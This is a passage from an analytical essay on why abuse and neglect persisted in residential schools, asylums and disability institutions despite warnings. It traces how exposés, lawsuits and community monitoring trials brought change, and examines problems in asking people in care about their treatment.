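The United States government commissioned a similar inquiry two decades after Bryce's tour. In 1926 the Secretary of the Interior asked a private body, the Institute for Government Research, to examine the government's treatment of Native Americans. Lewis Meriam led the survey, and his team's report, *The Problem of Indian Administration* (1928), called the care of children in the government's boarding schools "grossly inadequate". The schools were trying to feed each child on about eleven cents a day, plus whatever the school farm produced. Dormitories were overcrowded, and older pupils commonly worked half the day, which helped pay for the schools. The team wanted young children to live at home and go to day schools.

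The bureau that ran the schools must already have known about the eleven cents, since the figure came from its own budget. Meriam's team made it public, and they had standing as outsiders invited by a cabinet secretary. Congress voted more money for food and clothing within a few years. After 1933 a new commissioner, John Collier, opened day schools and closed some of the boarding schools. Many others stayed open, and in 1969 a Senate subcommittee was still condemning them. The Americans acted on more of their report than the Canadians had of theirs, but Collier also took office with a new government that wanted broader reform, so we can't credit the report alone.

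### Rival explanations

In both countries, then, information reached the top and the harm continued. Several motives could explain this without any reference to feedback.

The strongest evidence that cost kept conditions bad comes from the food at Canadian residential schools. Nutritionists from the federal health department began visiting the schools in 1946 and found the diet limited and the cooking poor. After two years, the head of their division reported no improvement at the schools they had visited and expected little without more money. In 1957 the government began reimbursing schools for food, up to an allowance that came to follow the nutritionists' estimates. Meals got better, although pupils had no more say than before.

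Cost doesn't explain all of the harm. One principal in a poor old building told Bryce that he left the windows open all night on whichever side was out of the wind, and that no doctor had come for eighteen months because nobody had been sick. If the principal's account was accurate, some of the deaths could have been avoided within the existing grant. Winterbourne View, more than a century later, was not short of money.

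Lack of political power may also help explain why the government spent so little on these children. Bryce pointed out that it budgeted $10,000 a year to control tuberculosis among 105,000 Indigenous people, while the city of Ottawa, with about the same population, spent over $33,000 on tuberculosis patients in 1919. Ottawa's residents could vote out their council, but most First Nations people could not vote in a federal election until 1960 unless they gave up their legal status. A government can spend too little on people because it doesn't know what they need or because they can't hold it to account, and budgets alone don't show which reason applies. To show that political power mattered, we would need to see spending change soon after a group gained the vote, with no new report on its condition.

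**Belief in assimilation.** Many officials thought the schools were right in principle, just as the managers of institutions for disabled people thought it right to keep them apart from society. This belief explains why the schools went on suppressing languages after parents objected. It doesn't explain the deaths nearly as well, because children who died could not be assimilated. In 1909 the minister told Bryce that the schools needed healthy pupils so that the expenditure would not be "rendered entirely nugatory". Bryce shared the belief in assimilation and was appalled anyway. If belief were the main cause, we would expect officials to have defended the harm as necessary, and similar institutions without this mission to have done much less of it. But the Irish industrial schools also underfed children, though they had no foreign culture to erase. Belief in assimilation therefore seems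 neither necessary nor sufficient to explain the hunger and disease, though contempt for the children's families probably made both easier to tolerate.

**Church and staff interests.** In the years after Bryce's tour, the leaders of the Protestant missionary societies in eastern Canada campaigned to close many of the schools because they were worried about the children's health and the growing cost to their organisations. Catholic officials and Protestant missionaries in the west opposed them. The eastern societies and their missionaries belonged to the same churches and had much the same information, but the missionaries' life's work was in the schools. If ignorance had kept the schools open, the missionaries should have been the first to want change, because they were closest to the children.

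The financial interest in enrolment also lasted. A 1956 handbook for Catholic principals advised them to keep schools at or above their authorised enrolment, because a smaller school would lose revenue. To separate the effect of this motive from that of missing feedback, researchers could check whether schools where staff income did not depend on enrolment turned sick children away.

Officials had no ready alternative to the boarding schools. Effective drugs for tuberculosis arrived only in the 1940s, when deaths from the disease made their final fall. Children sent home might have died there. Day schools existed, but on an average day fewer than half of their enrolled pupils attended. A well-meaning official could have concluded that the boarding schools were the least bad choice.

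But the lack of an alternative is a weak explanation, because the files show that officials turned down several proposals rather than trying them and failing. Bryce suggested small tent hospitals for pupils with tuberculosis. He also pointed to the city of Hamilton, which had cut its death rate from the disease by nearly 75 percent between 1904 and 1917, without any drug that could cure it. Stone gave the government a plan with a cost estimate, and it chose to spend less.

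The best test of the effect of missing feedback would be a school where parents or pupils gained the power to insist on changes while the money, staff and official aim stayed the same. The Kitamaat boycott of 1922 came closest, but to serve as a test, it would need a record of what the pupils ate afterwards.

### Three failures

In Canada, the people in charge knew about the harm, so ignorance alone can't explain why it continued. The department had figures from the schools and later from its own medical officer, but it made only limited reforms and then stopped pursuing the matter. Still, it would be too crude to say "they knew" of every institution, because those in charge could fail people in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

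Some did not know, like the matron at Bethlem and the inspectors at Whorlton Hall. Better measurement and asking people in private both help in such cases.

Others in charge heard about the harm but did not believe it. Winterbourne View's manager dismissed Tom's allegations, and some Canadian principals thought the danger of infection was exaggerated. More reports of the same kind won't help much, because the listener discounts each one. Evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker's word can help, such as the BBC's films or the Irish weight records, and so can an investigator whose job is to test the claim.

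Scott and the governments he served knew about the harm and believed it was real, but nobody could make them act. Another study would have told Scott little. A court could have pushed him to act, as could a minister who feared losing votes, or parents who could keep their children home without a threat of prosecution. At Belle Vue House, the inspectors themselves lacked the power to act, but the effect on patients would have been the same.

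An official whom nobody can force to act on bad figures has little reason to keep collecting them, since they can only embarrass him. That may be part of why a department with 287 paid medical officers could not tell Bryce in 1918 what its wards were dying of.

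## What finally closed or changed these institutions?

Change usually came when somebody outside the institution could force it, often years after the first warning. Staff who talked to newspapers started some changes. Others came through television, the courts or, in Canada, former pupils.

### Staff who went to the public

Montagu Lomax, a retired general practitioner, worked as a doctor at Prestwich Asylum in Lancashire from 1917 to 1919. In 1921 he published *The Experiences of an Asylum Doctor*, which described a place that confined its patients and did little to treat them. Within ten days members of Parliament were asking questions about it. The Spectator (1921) described the book as perhaps the clearest statement of the case against the asylums, but added that the most obvious reforms were out of the question for the moment because they would cost public money.

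The Ministry of Health appointed a departmental committee to investigate. According to Hansard's *Asylum Administration*, part of the official record of Parliament, Lomax was unwilling to give evidence to it because of how the ministry had set it up. The asylum workers' union refused to choose a representative for it. Hansard (1922) also records that a member demanded a royal commission and mentioned that the asylums held some 6,000 former servicemen. These men had a claim on public sympathy that most patients lacked.

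Senior officials privately considered Lomax's book temperate and well founded, and saw a chance to win public support for reforms they already wanted. So the book gave the ministry political support more than information. The government appointed a royal commission in 1924, a few months after a jury awarded a former patient, William Harnett, £25,000 for wrongful detention. Appeal courts later overturned most of the award. The commission's work led to the Mental Treatment Act of 1930, which let people enter public mental hospitals voluntarily and leave on 72 hours' notice. *Montagu Lomax* (2021), an article in a medical history journal, says his book helped bring about reform and that his own profession harshly criticized him for it. Some of what he described could still be seen at Prestwich in the 1960s.

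Ely Hospital in Cardiff had about 600 beds, mostly for people with intellectual disabilities. In January 1964 a nurse complained that a colleague had ill-treated a patient. Managers found the charge "not proven" and changed the nurse's duties, leaving the nurse little choice but to resign. In 1967 a nursing assistant, called XY by the official inquiry, sent his allegations to a Sunday newspaper, the *News of the World*. The newspaper forwarded them to the health minister and then published them, and an inquiry chaired by the barrister Geoffrey Howe opened that December.

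Howe's committee published its report in March 1969, with its conclusions in *Chapter 13 of Report on Ely Hospital*. The committee thought XY was wrong to blame malice for most of the incidents, which it attributed to rough, old-fashioned nursing by untrained staff. But it found his concern well justified. A children's ward designed for 50 had room for no more than 30 and had half the staff it needed. A second nurse, who had seen a colleague treat patients violently, lost his job on an unfounded charge in January 1968, while the inquiry was already under way.

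For years, the Ministry of Health had sent hospitals circulars about raising standards. The regional hospital board had the power to improve Ely but did not use it, and nobody inspected the hospital. The committee noted that Ely had no "champions" and no pressure group to argue its case. Three weeks after the report came out, a minister told Parliament that the government had begun or completed action on 38 of its 45 recommendations (Hansard, 1969). That was the government's own count, and "begun" could mean very little. The unfinished items included hospital inspection and the investigation of complaints, which would have mattered most to anyone who complained as XY had. Later that year the government created a visiting service for long-stay hospitals, but it could only advise them. Ely closed in 1996.

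### Television and the courts

Senator Robert Kennedy visited Willowbrook, New York's overcrowded institution on Staten Island, in 1965 and compared it to a snake pit. But by 1971 a hiring freeze had left its wards with even fewer attendants. A young doctor there, Michael Wilkins, encouraged parents to organise, and in January 1972 the institution dismissed him. He still had a key and used it to let in the television reporter Geraldo Rivera and a camera crew.

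Rivera's film of naked, neglected residents aired that month, and in March parents and civil liberties lawyers sued the state in federal court. In 1973 the judge declined to recognise a constitutional right to treatment but ruled that residents had a right to protection from harm. In 1975 the state accepted a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce, which set minimum staffing and required the state to move all but 250 residents out by 1981. The state missed that deadline, and Willowbrook closed in 1987. Rivera achieved more than Kennedy had in 1965. The film brought wider outrage, and the parents now had lawyers. Credibility can't explain the difference, because few people had doubted Kennedy's account.

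Pennhurst, a state institution outside Philadelphia, shows what television did without a lawsuit, because a local station broadcast a film about it in 1968, six years before anyone sued. According to the institution's yearly figures, reproduced in *The Pennhurst Longitudinal Study* (Conroy and Bradley, 1985), 43 residents moved to group homes, their families or other ordinary housing in 1967. The number rose to 237 in 1970 and fell to 35 by 1976. The film probably helped cause the rise, although a 1966 state law had also promoted services outside institutions. The faster pace lasted only about three years.

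In May 1974 the lawyer David Ferleger sued on behalf of Terri Lee Halderman, a resident of Pennhurst. The state did not seriously dispute the facts about conditions there, but argued that the proposed remedy went beyond a court's powers. In December 1977 Judge Raymond Broderick ruled that Pennhurst could not provide adequate care. The following March he ordered the state to find places in the community for everyone there, whereas other judges had mostly ordered institutions to improve.

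The state appealed, and only 43 residents moved to ordinary housing in 1979 and 38 in 1980. Broderick then set numerical targets for the next two years, and fined the state $10,000 a day when it stopped paying for the official who supervised the order. Moves rose to 85 in 1981 and 177 in 1982. Admissions fell sooner, from 20 people in 1977 to a total of two in the next seven years, even though an appeals court struck down the judge's ban on admissions in 1979.

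Pennsylvania also won twice in the Supreme Court, in 1981 and 1984, on the legal basis of the order, but it still agreed in July 1984 to close Pennhurst, which shut in 1987. State officials said they had always wanted to shrink it. Most of the people Conroy and Bradley interviewed thought closure would have been extremely difficult without the lawsuit as a "political shield" against unions, legislators and parents. Pennsylvania's officials, like those who read Lomax, could use outside pressure to do what they said they already wanted.

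Some parents opposed the transfers, which complicates the idea that families can speak for people in care. An association of parents and employees, with money from the public employees' union, asked the Supreme Court to stop the transfers. These parents had reason to fear that a small group home might close and leave their child with nowhere to go.

### What happened to Pennhurst's residents

The federal health department paid for a five-year study of the 1,154 people who lived at Pennhurst on 17 March 1978, the day of Broderick's order. On average they were 39 years old and had spent 24 years in institutions. Conroy and Bradley report that 86 percent had severe or profound disabilities, and just over half did not speak.

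The researchers assessed residents' everyday skills, such as dressing and communicating, and their behaviour problems. They compared people who had moved out of Pennhurst with similar people still living there, and with their own earlier scores. They inspected the homes, interviewed residents who could answer questions, and surveyed families before and after the move. In the interviews they used a scale of smiling faces and checked for people who answered yes or no to everything.

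Residents who moved made gains in skills and learning, and they spoke positively about their new homes. Families who had worried about the move tended to see its benefits afterwards, but still feared that the homes would not last. Community care cost less than care at Pennhurst, where the daily cost per resident, adjusted for inflation, rose from $71 in 1977–78 to $98 in 1983–84 as fewer people shared the fixed costs.

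The study did not randomly assign residents to move or stay, so those who moved may have differed in ways the matching missed. Staff who know a person usually fill in such skill scales, and the staff changed when the person moved. The researchers could learn little from interviews about the half of the residents who did not speak. Those who moved also received unusually well-funded, court-supervised services, so people who left other institutions with less help may have done worse.

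The families' worry about stability was reasonable. Of the 269 community homes that served the residents between 1980 and 1984, only 143 still had the same address and provider at the end. Some former residents had trouble getting medical and psychiatric care, and waiting lists grew in the region, partly because money went to people covered by the lawsuit. *The Jackson Longitudinal Study*, a later study of people who had left institutions in New Mexico, also reported good results. Access to the community was acceptable or excellent in 73 to 88 percent of observations after the move.

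### Former pupils in court

Most Canadian residential schools closed before their former pupils had much power over the government. After the Second World War the government began moving Indigenous children into ordinary provincial schools, and in 1969 it ended its partnership with the churches. Most of the remaining schools closed over about the next ten years. But in 1970, when the government planned to close the Blue Quills school in Alberta and send its pupils to a school in a nearby town, parents and other community members occupied the building for over two weeks, and the government agreed to let them run it.

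Former pupils had to wait much longer for a remedy. From 1927 to 1951 Canadian law made it an offence to raise money for Indigenous legal claims without the government's permission, and many survivors did not speak publicly about abuse until the 1990s. In October 1990 Phil Fontaine, a Manitoba chief, spoke on television about the abuse he had suffered at school. Other survivors sued, and by the early 2000s the government faced more than 10,000 claims.

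Former pupils of the Mohawk Institute brought a class action in 1998, but two courts refused to let them sue as a group. Ontario's highest court reversed those decisions in December 2004, and the following May the government appointed a former Supreme Court judge to negotiate. The settlement, which took effect in 2007, paid former pupils for having attended, paid more for serious abuse, and set up the Truth and Reconciliation Commission.

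The last schools had closed about ten years earlier, so the lawsuits can't explain the closures. The lawsuits did secure money, an official record and, in 2008, a prime minister's apology. Former pupils, whose complaints had no effect when they were children, won these things as adults with lawyers and the right to vote.

| Case | An early warning | A major response | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
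| English asylums | Lomax's book, 1921 | Mental Treatment Act, 1930 | 9 |
| Ely | A nurse's complaint, 1964 | Inquiry report, 1969 | 5 |
| Willowbrook | Kennedy's visit, 1965 | Consent judgment, 1975 | 10 |
| Pennhurst | Television film, 1968 | Broderick's order, 1978 | 10 |
| Canadian schools | Bryce's report, 1907 | Settlement in force, 2007 | 100 |

The true delays were longer than the table shows, because it starts with warnings that left a clear record. Former patients were complaining about English asylums decades before Lomax was born. The responses also differ a great deal, since an inquiry report is easier to get than a court order. But in all three cases that reached the courts, it took longer for anybody to sue than for the lawsuit to bring a response. At Willowbrook it took seven years to sue and three more to get a response, and at Pennhurst it took six and four.

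### Drugs, money and new ideas

The exposés and lawsuits came during a general decline in institutions that had separate causes. Doctors usually mention drugs first. Chlorpromazine, the first effective drug for psychosis, reached American hospitals in 1954, and the number of patients in public mental hospitals began to fall after 1955.

If drugs had been the main cause, however, we would expect a larger fall sooner. These hospitals held about 559,000 people in 1955, 475,000 in 1965 and 193,000 in 1975, a fall of 15 percent in the first decade and 59 percent in the second. In 1965, Congress created Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes. Medicaid would not pay for most adults under 65 in mental hospitals, but it did pay for nursing homes, so a state could save money by moving elderly patients there.

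Historians and sociologists weigh these causes differently. The sociologist William Gronfein argued in the 1980s that Medicaid did more to empty the hospitals than the drugs did. Andrew Scull's account centred on the cost of running them. Gerald Grob, a historian of American mental health policy, gave more weight to a combination of federal policy, new ideas in psychiatry and changes in the patients themselves. Few scholars now think the drugs alone explain why the hospitals emptied, though the drugs probably made many discharges easier.

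Drugs explain even less of the decline in institutions for people with intellectual disabilities, since no drug treated the disability. The population of these American public institutions began to fall in the late 1960s, partly because beliefs changed. Scandinavian reformers argued that disabled people should live as much like everyone else as possible, and parents' associations campaigned for services near home. In 1975 Congress required public schools to take disabled children, which gave parents an alternative to sending a child away. Pennhurst's admissions were already falling before the court order, from 81 in 1975 to 20 in 1977.

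Federal money made closure easier to afford. From 1981 states could apply for a waiver to spend Medicaid money on community care. Pennsylvania officials told Conroy and Bradley that the waiver made closing Pennhurst financially possible. Conroy and Bradley replied that the state would not have had enough savings to reinvest if the judge's orders had not already reduced the number of residents. On their account, closure at that time needed both the court and the money. A particular institution can stay open for decades during a general decline, so a lawsuit may matter a great deal to its residents even if the institution would have closed eventually.

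### Where people went

Some closures mainly moved people into other institutions. According to Grob, American nursing homes held about 222,000 people with mental disorders in 1963 and 427,000 in 1969. Many of these homes were also custodial, and the unreported falls described earlier show how hard such homes can be to monitor from outside.

The economists Steven Raphael and Michael Stoll estimated that the emptying of mental hospitals accounted for 4 to 7 percent of the growth in American imprisonment between 1980 and 2000. That is a smaller share than people often suppose, but it still represents tens of thousands of people. Many of them had never been in a state hospital but would probably have entered one in an earlier decade. Some discharged patients became homeless, though homelessness rose most sharply in the 1980s, after most of the discharges, when cheap housing was also disappearing.

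Better-planned closures had better results. The psychiatrist Julian Leff and his team followed some 670 long-stay patients from two London hospitals, Friern and Claybury, for five years after discharge. Most were still living outside hospital, and very few were homeless or in prison. Even good community care may carry risks, though. In 1996 David Strauss and Theodore Kastner reported that Californians with intellectual disabilities died at a higher rate in the community than comparable people in institutions. Other researchers disputed their figures. If Strauss and Kastner were right, residents might still prefer to live in the community, but their families would want to know the risk.

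### English hospitals in 2026

England has closed its old long-stay institutions, but smaller hospitals still hold people with intellectual disabilities and autistic people. After the Winterbourne View scandal, the government promised to move people out of these hospitals but missed its first deadline in 2014. The NHS then promised to cut the number of inpatients to less than half its 2015 level by March 2024. The Herald (2024) reported that the number had fallen by about 30 percent.

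The total has risen since then. The Challenging Behaviour Foundation's *Transforming Care* reports 2,125 inpatients in August 2026, including 215 children, compared with 2,910 in March 2015. The fall since 2015 is almost entirely among people with learning disabilities, the British term for intellectual disabilities, whose numbers dropped from 2,295 to 885. Over the same period, the number of autistic inpatients without a learning disability rose by more than 170 percent, which may be partly due to better diagnosis of autism. Of the inpatients with a learning disability, 27 percent had been in hospital for more than ten years. In July 2026, 210 people were clinically ready to leave but were still in hospital, mainly because they lacked suitable housing and social care.

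The official total comes from the NHS bodies that pay for the places, and NHS England's *Statistics on people with a learning disability and autistic people* (2026) acknowledges that they do not always keep their entries up to date. In October 2025 the total was 2,020 people, according to the National Autistic Society's *Number of autistic people in mental health hospitals* (2025). A separate dataset, which NHS England compiles from hospitals' own records, gave 3,975 for the same month. The two counts cover somewhat different groups, so both may be right, but the government's target uses the smaller one.

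The UK's *Mental Health Act 2025* became law on 18 December 2025. Once its main provisions take effect, doctors will no longer be able to detain people for treatment under section 3 of the older act solely because they are autistic or have a learning disability. Doctors will still be able to detain them for a short assessment or to treat a separate psychiatric disorder, and courts will still be able to send offenders to hospital.

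The act also requires a review of each detained patient's case at least once a year, if the patient consents, or if the patient lacks the capacity to decide and a review is in his or her interests. The NHS body that pays for the patient's place arranges the review. Doctors must consider the review's recommendations but don't have to follow them.

These provisions are not yet in force. Some other parts of the act took effect on 18 February 2026, but Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* gives no date for the rest. According to the law firm GT Stewart's *Major amendments to the Mental Health Act come into force*, the limit on detention will not take effect until there are enough community services, and the whole act may take eight to ten years to implement. The reason for the delay is sensible, since a person discharged from hospital with nowhere to go may be worse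 off. But the delay also lets the government decide when the limit starts, and the government has missed its targets for building those services.

The British Institute of Human Rights' *Five human rights changes in the Mental Health Act 2025* reports warnings that people may then be detained through a different law, the criminal courts or an inappropriate psychiatric diagnosis. If more of them went to prison, the official count of hospital inpatients would fall, which would look like progress.

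## Would asking the people in care have been enough?

Hardly any of the institutions described so far asked the people inside how staff treated them and then acted on the answers, so their records can't show what asking would have changed. The best evidence comes from rural clinics in Uganda. Researchers chose at random which communities would get help in judging their clinic and confronting its staff, so any later difference between those communities and the rest is probably due to that help.

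### Village meetings in Uganda

In the early 2000s, about half the staff of a typical Ugandan clinic were absent on any given day, and patients waited more than two hours on average. In *Power to the People*, Björkman and Svensson (2009) reported a trial with 50 public clinics in nine districts. For half of them, local organisations gave villagers a report card on their own clinic's performance and held meetings at which villagers and staff agreed on a plan. A year later, 26 percent fewer children under five were dying around the clinics with report cards than around the others, and the clinics with report cards were seeing 20 percent more outpatients.

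Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson (2017), in *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring*, found that most of the gain had lasted more than four years after the start, with deaths of children under five still 23 percent lower. They also tested a cheaper version at 25 more clinics, 13 of which got the meetings but no report card. It had little effect on staff behaviour, the quality of care or children's health. The plans from these meetings mostly asked the authorities and charities for more money and supplies, while villagers with a report card had concentrated on things the staff could change themselves, such as absences, opening hours and waiting times. Without figures, people apparently couldn't tell how much of the bad service was the staff's fault.

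Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) then tried to repeat the result in a much larger trial, reported in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, which followed 7,288 households around 187 clinics in sixteen districts. They copied the earlier programme as closely as they could, with report cards, village meetings that drew about 100 people on average, a joint meeting with staff, and return visits every six months. After 20 months, care was slightly better. Patients were 2.3 percentage points more likely to say that someone had explained their diagnosis clearly, clinics were 5.9 points less likely to have run out of important drugs, and patients were slightly more satisfied. But villagers put no more pressure on staff than before, they didn't use the clinics more, and just as many children died.

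Raffler and colleagues think the main reason for the difference is that Ugandan children had become much healthier in the ten years between the trials. The table gives their comparison of six trials of similar programmes. The death rates are national, except in the Indian case, where they are for the state.

| Trial and starting year | Deaths under five per 1,000 births at the start | More pressure on staff? | More use of clinics? | Fewer child deaths? |
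|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uttar Pradesh, India, 2016 | 78 | Not reported | Yes | Unclear |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No | No |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No | Not reported |
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No | Not reported |

The Indian result is unclear because Raffler and colleagues describe it differently in their text and table. Apart from that result, programmes of this kind saved children only where many were dying and the programme brought more people to the clinics. In the later Ugandan trial, too, child deaths fell in the areas where they had been most common. Six trials are few, and results for parts of a sample are less reliable than results for the whole. Chance may also have made the early effect look larger than it was, since that trial had only 50 clinics. The return visit couldn't rule this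 out because it covered the same 50.

All these users could avoid the government clinics. At the start of the later trial, only 45 percent of households with a health problem that needed treatment had gone to one, while 17 percent had gone to a private or charity clinic and 32 percent had treated themselves or seen a traditional healer. Raffler and colleagues left out clinics in prisons and on military bases, so their trial doesn't show what people in custody would have done. Unlike a villager, an asylum patient who complained about a nurse still had to live in that nurse's ward.

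The programmes seem to have saved children by bringing sick people to a clinic who would otherwise have stayed at home. That would not work in an institution such as an asylum either, because the patients are already there. The remaining mechanism is pressure on the staff, which rose only in the 2004 trial. People who live together might organise more easily than scattered villagers, and they have far more at stake, but the staff can also punish them far more easily.

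### Answering yes

The Ugandan researchers could mostly take people's answers at face value. That is harder with people who have intellectual disabilities, as the psychologist Carol Sigelman and her colleagues showed in 1981. They asked pairs of questions with opposite meanings, such as whether the person was usually happy and whether they were usually sad. Many people said yes to both. Psychologists use the term "acquiescence" for this tendency to agree regardless of the question. Everyone does it to some extent, but Sigelman and her colleagues found it more often in people with more severe disabilities.

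Acquiescence, the tendency to say yes whatever the question, lets an interviewer get almost any result by choosing the wording. Suppose that of a hospital's 100 residents, 40 say yes to everything, 30 feel safe and 30 feel afraid. If an inspector asks "Do you feel safe here?", 70 residents say yes. If he asks "Do you feel afraid here?", 70 also say yes. An inspector who asks only the first question will report that most residents feel safe.

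Asking both questions exposes the problem. If everyone answered accurately, the two groups would add up to 100, but they add up to 140. The extra 40 are the people who agree with everything. The inspector can set their answers aside and see that the other 60 are evenly divided, but he still won't know how the 40 feel, and they may be the people most afraid of the staff.

Researchers have since developed better ways to ask. Sigelman's group tried questions that offered two choices instead of yes or no, which reduced the problem, although some people then tended to pick whichever choice came last. *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* reviews later work and reports that biased answers become more likely as questions become harder to understand. Negative wording, abstract ideas and questions about how often something happens all cause difficulty.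 *Effect of Indoor Climbing on Occupational Self-Efficacy and Employability*, a trial with workers in sheltered workshops, used an adapted questionnaire with plain words and no negatives. The interviewer laid out cards with the only three possible answers, "Yes", "Somewhat" and "No".

Pictures and recordings help many people but not everyone. In *Experiences of participation in people with intellectual disability*, most participants found a survey with pictures and read-aloud text easy, but one said there were so many pictures that it was hard to know what to answer. *The adaptation of self-report measures* (Kooijmans, Mercera and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 years of recommendations for such methods, few of which had been well researched, according to a summary on the Society of Clinical Psychology's website. Help from a carer can also distort the answers. A chapter of Kooijmans's doctoral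 thesis (2025) reports that helping children and young people fill in such questionnaires introduces bias.

The psychologist Mark Rapley challenged the idea that acquiescence is a trait of the people who answer. *Questioning the answer*, a study of conversations with young people with intellectual disabilities, draws on his argument that the apparent bias may come as much from the way the interviewer asks. In ordinary conversation, somebody who repeats a question usually wasn't happy with the first answer. A resident who switches from no to yes when asked again may simply be following that convention.

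If Rapley is right, interviewers are partly at fault and can correct the problem, and officials have less excuse for ignoring what residents tell them. Acquiescence is also a weak reason to dismiss a complaint that nobody prompted. Tom told his family about the abuse at Winterbourne View himself, and eagerness to agree with a questioner can't explain that.

### Contentment after decades inside

Even someone who answers carefully and truthfully may have learned to want very little. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed such adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. An adaptive preference is a wish or satisfaction that has shrunk to fit what a person can get. Elster meant a change that happens without the person noticing, not a deliberate decision to make the best of one's circumstances.

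In a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, 48.5 percent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 percent of widows did. The economist Amartya Sen didn't believe the widows were healthier, because they were among the poorest and worst treated people in Bengal. He thought they had stopped expecting good health and no longer noticed its absence. Assigning doctors according to those answers would have strongly favored the widowers.

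A woman who entered an institution for disabled people at 12 might tell a visitor, at 50, that she is happy and doesn't want to leave. She may have adapted to a bad life. She may also be right about what suits her, since her friends are there and she knows every nurse. Or she may be afraid that the visitor will repeat her answer to the staff. The visitor can't tell which from her answer alone.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum considers more than the person's answer in such cases. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she lists what a government should make available to everybody, such as bodily health, safety from assault, and some control over one's surroundings. On her view, if the woman had no way to leave and nobody protected her from violence, her contentment wouldn't excuse the institution. Nussbaum would not force her to move, because the list is about what people are able to do.

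The danger of this approach is that benefactors have long had lists of what was good for people, and Duncan Campbell Scott could have written one. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has also argued that others are too quick to call disabled people's satisfaction with their lives adaptive, when disabled people may know something that others don't. An official who treats complaints as symptoms and contentment as adaptation can dismiss anything the people in care say about their lives.

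Adaptation usually works in one direction, though, which limits how far officials can use it as an excuse for ignoring complaints. People who have learned to expect little will probably complain less than their treatment deserves, so adaptation is a reason to doubt reports of contentment and to take complaints more seriously. If Sen was right, the widows he described were wrong to say they were well, but his argument would not justify ignoring a widow who said she was ill.

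The visitor could also offer the woman weekends in a small group home, then a month, with a firm promise that she could come back, so that she had something to compare with the ward. Pennhurst's former residents spoke well of their new homes. They may simply have adapted again, but they had lived in both places, whereas a woman who has lived on one ward since she was 12 can compare it only with other people's descriptions.

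### Satisfied patients who died sooner

Satisfaction ratings can mislead even when people are free to go elsewhere. "The Cost of Satisfaction" (Fenton et al., 2012) used a national survey that asked more than 50,000 American adults how well their doctors had listened, explained things, shown respect and taken time, and how they rated their care overall. The study tracked deaths among about 36,000 of them for an average of nearly four years. The most satisfied quarter were 26 percent more likely to die than the least satisfied quarter, after adjustment for age, income, illness and other differences. The most satisfied quarter also spent about 9 percent more on care and were more likely to be admitted to hospital.

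Fenton and his colleagues suggested that doctors might please patients by agreeing to unnecessary drugs and tests, some of which do harm. Prendergast made the same point about officials who avoid complaints by giving clients whatever they ask for.

The study can't show that this is what happened. Very ill people see their doctors often and may come to like them, and survey questions about health capture only part of how ill someone is, so illness might explain both the satisfaction and the deaths. When Fenton's group excluded the sickest people to address this, the link between satisfaction and death became stronger. That counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people can be seriously ill before they know it.

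In 2015, other researchers re-examined much of the same data and found that the link depended on which survey question and which causes of death they looked at, and that many people gave a different rating a year later. A single rating is therefore a weak basis for predicting a death four years later. Cathal Doyle and colleagues' 2013 systematic review of 55 studies found that better patient experience mostly went together with safer and more effective care.

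Fenton's study suggests that satisfaction and health are separate, and that one can improve without the other. It doesn't show that pleasing patients kills them. Raffler and colleagues saw the same separation in Uganda, where patients became more satisfied but no healthier. The recovery rate was misleading because superintendents decided what to count as a cure. A satisfaction survey takes that decision away from them, but staff can still raise the score without improving the care, for instance by being charming.

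### People who can't answer

Just over half of Pennhurst's residents didn't speak, and many of them couldn't have been interviewed by any method. Infants can't answer questions either. Someone has to speak for them, and every candidate has drawbacks. Parents know the person best but may depend on the institution to keep housing their child. Staff see the person every day but would be reporting on themselves. An independent advocate has neither problem but may hardly know the person.

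Researchers have tested how well substitutes answer for others by comparing their answers with those of people who can also answer for themselves. The two tend to agree about visible matters, such as whether the person can dress without help, and agree less about pain or mood. Koraal's *Zelfrapportage-instrumenten voor mensen met een licht verstandelijke beperking*, a Dutch care organisation's summary of the 2022 review, rates reports by others as less reliable and accurate than people's own. Nobody can run the same check for people who have never been able to answer, so how well others speak for them is largely unknown.

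Courts have had to decide for people who couldn't tell them what they wanted. In 1976 a Massachusetts judge considered the case of Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukaemia who had lived in state institutions for more than fifty years and communicated by gestures and grunts. Chemotherapy offered some chance of a few more months, and most patients accept it. The judge decided against it, partly because Saikewicz wouldn't have understood why people were causing him pain. The state's highest court agreed, saying that a judge should try to make the choice the patient would make if he could understand his situation, including the fact that he would not understand it during treatment.

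Lawyers call this substituted judgment. It makes sense for someone who once had opinions that friends can recall, but Saikewicz had never been able to state a view on such a question. The judge had to imagine one, and judges may imagine a view close to their own.

Signs that don't depend on words can reduce the guesswork. In the 1940s the psychoanalyst René Spitz compared babies in a foundling home with babies cared for by their mothers in a prison nursery. The foundling home was clean and fed the babies well, but each nurse looked after at least eight of them. Within two years 34 of its 91 babies had died, some of them in a measles epidemic, while no baby died in the prison nursery. Critics later found serious faults in Spitz's methods, and the two groups of babies came from different families. Even so, a trustee who compared the foundling home's deaths with those elsewhere would have had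 good reason to ask questions.

Deaths are hard to dispute, but they come too late to help the person who died. Weight records give an earlier warning, as Dr. McCabe's did in Ireland. Distress can show within minutes, and nurses now score it in infants from the face, legs, movement, crying and how easily the child calms down. For adults with profound disabilities, carers can write down how each person looks when content and when upset, because the same expression may mean different things in different people.

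Staff can also suppress the signs of suffering without relieving it. Until the 1980s surgeons often operated on premature babies with little or no pain relief, partly because many doctors believed that such young babies hardly felt pain and that strong painkillers were dangerous for them. Anaesthetists gave the babies a drug that paralysed the muscles, so they lay still. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and his colleagues published a small randomised trial in which some babies also received fentanyl, a strong painkiller. The others had much larger surges of stress hormones, which the surgeon couldn't see, and more complications after surgery.

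### Electric shocks in Massachusetts

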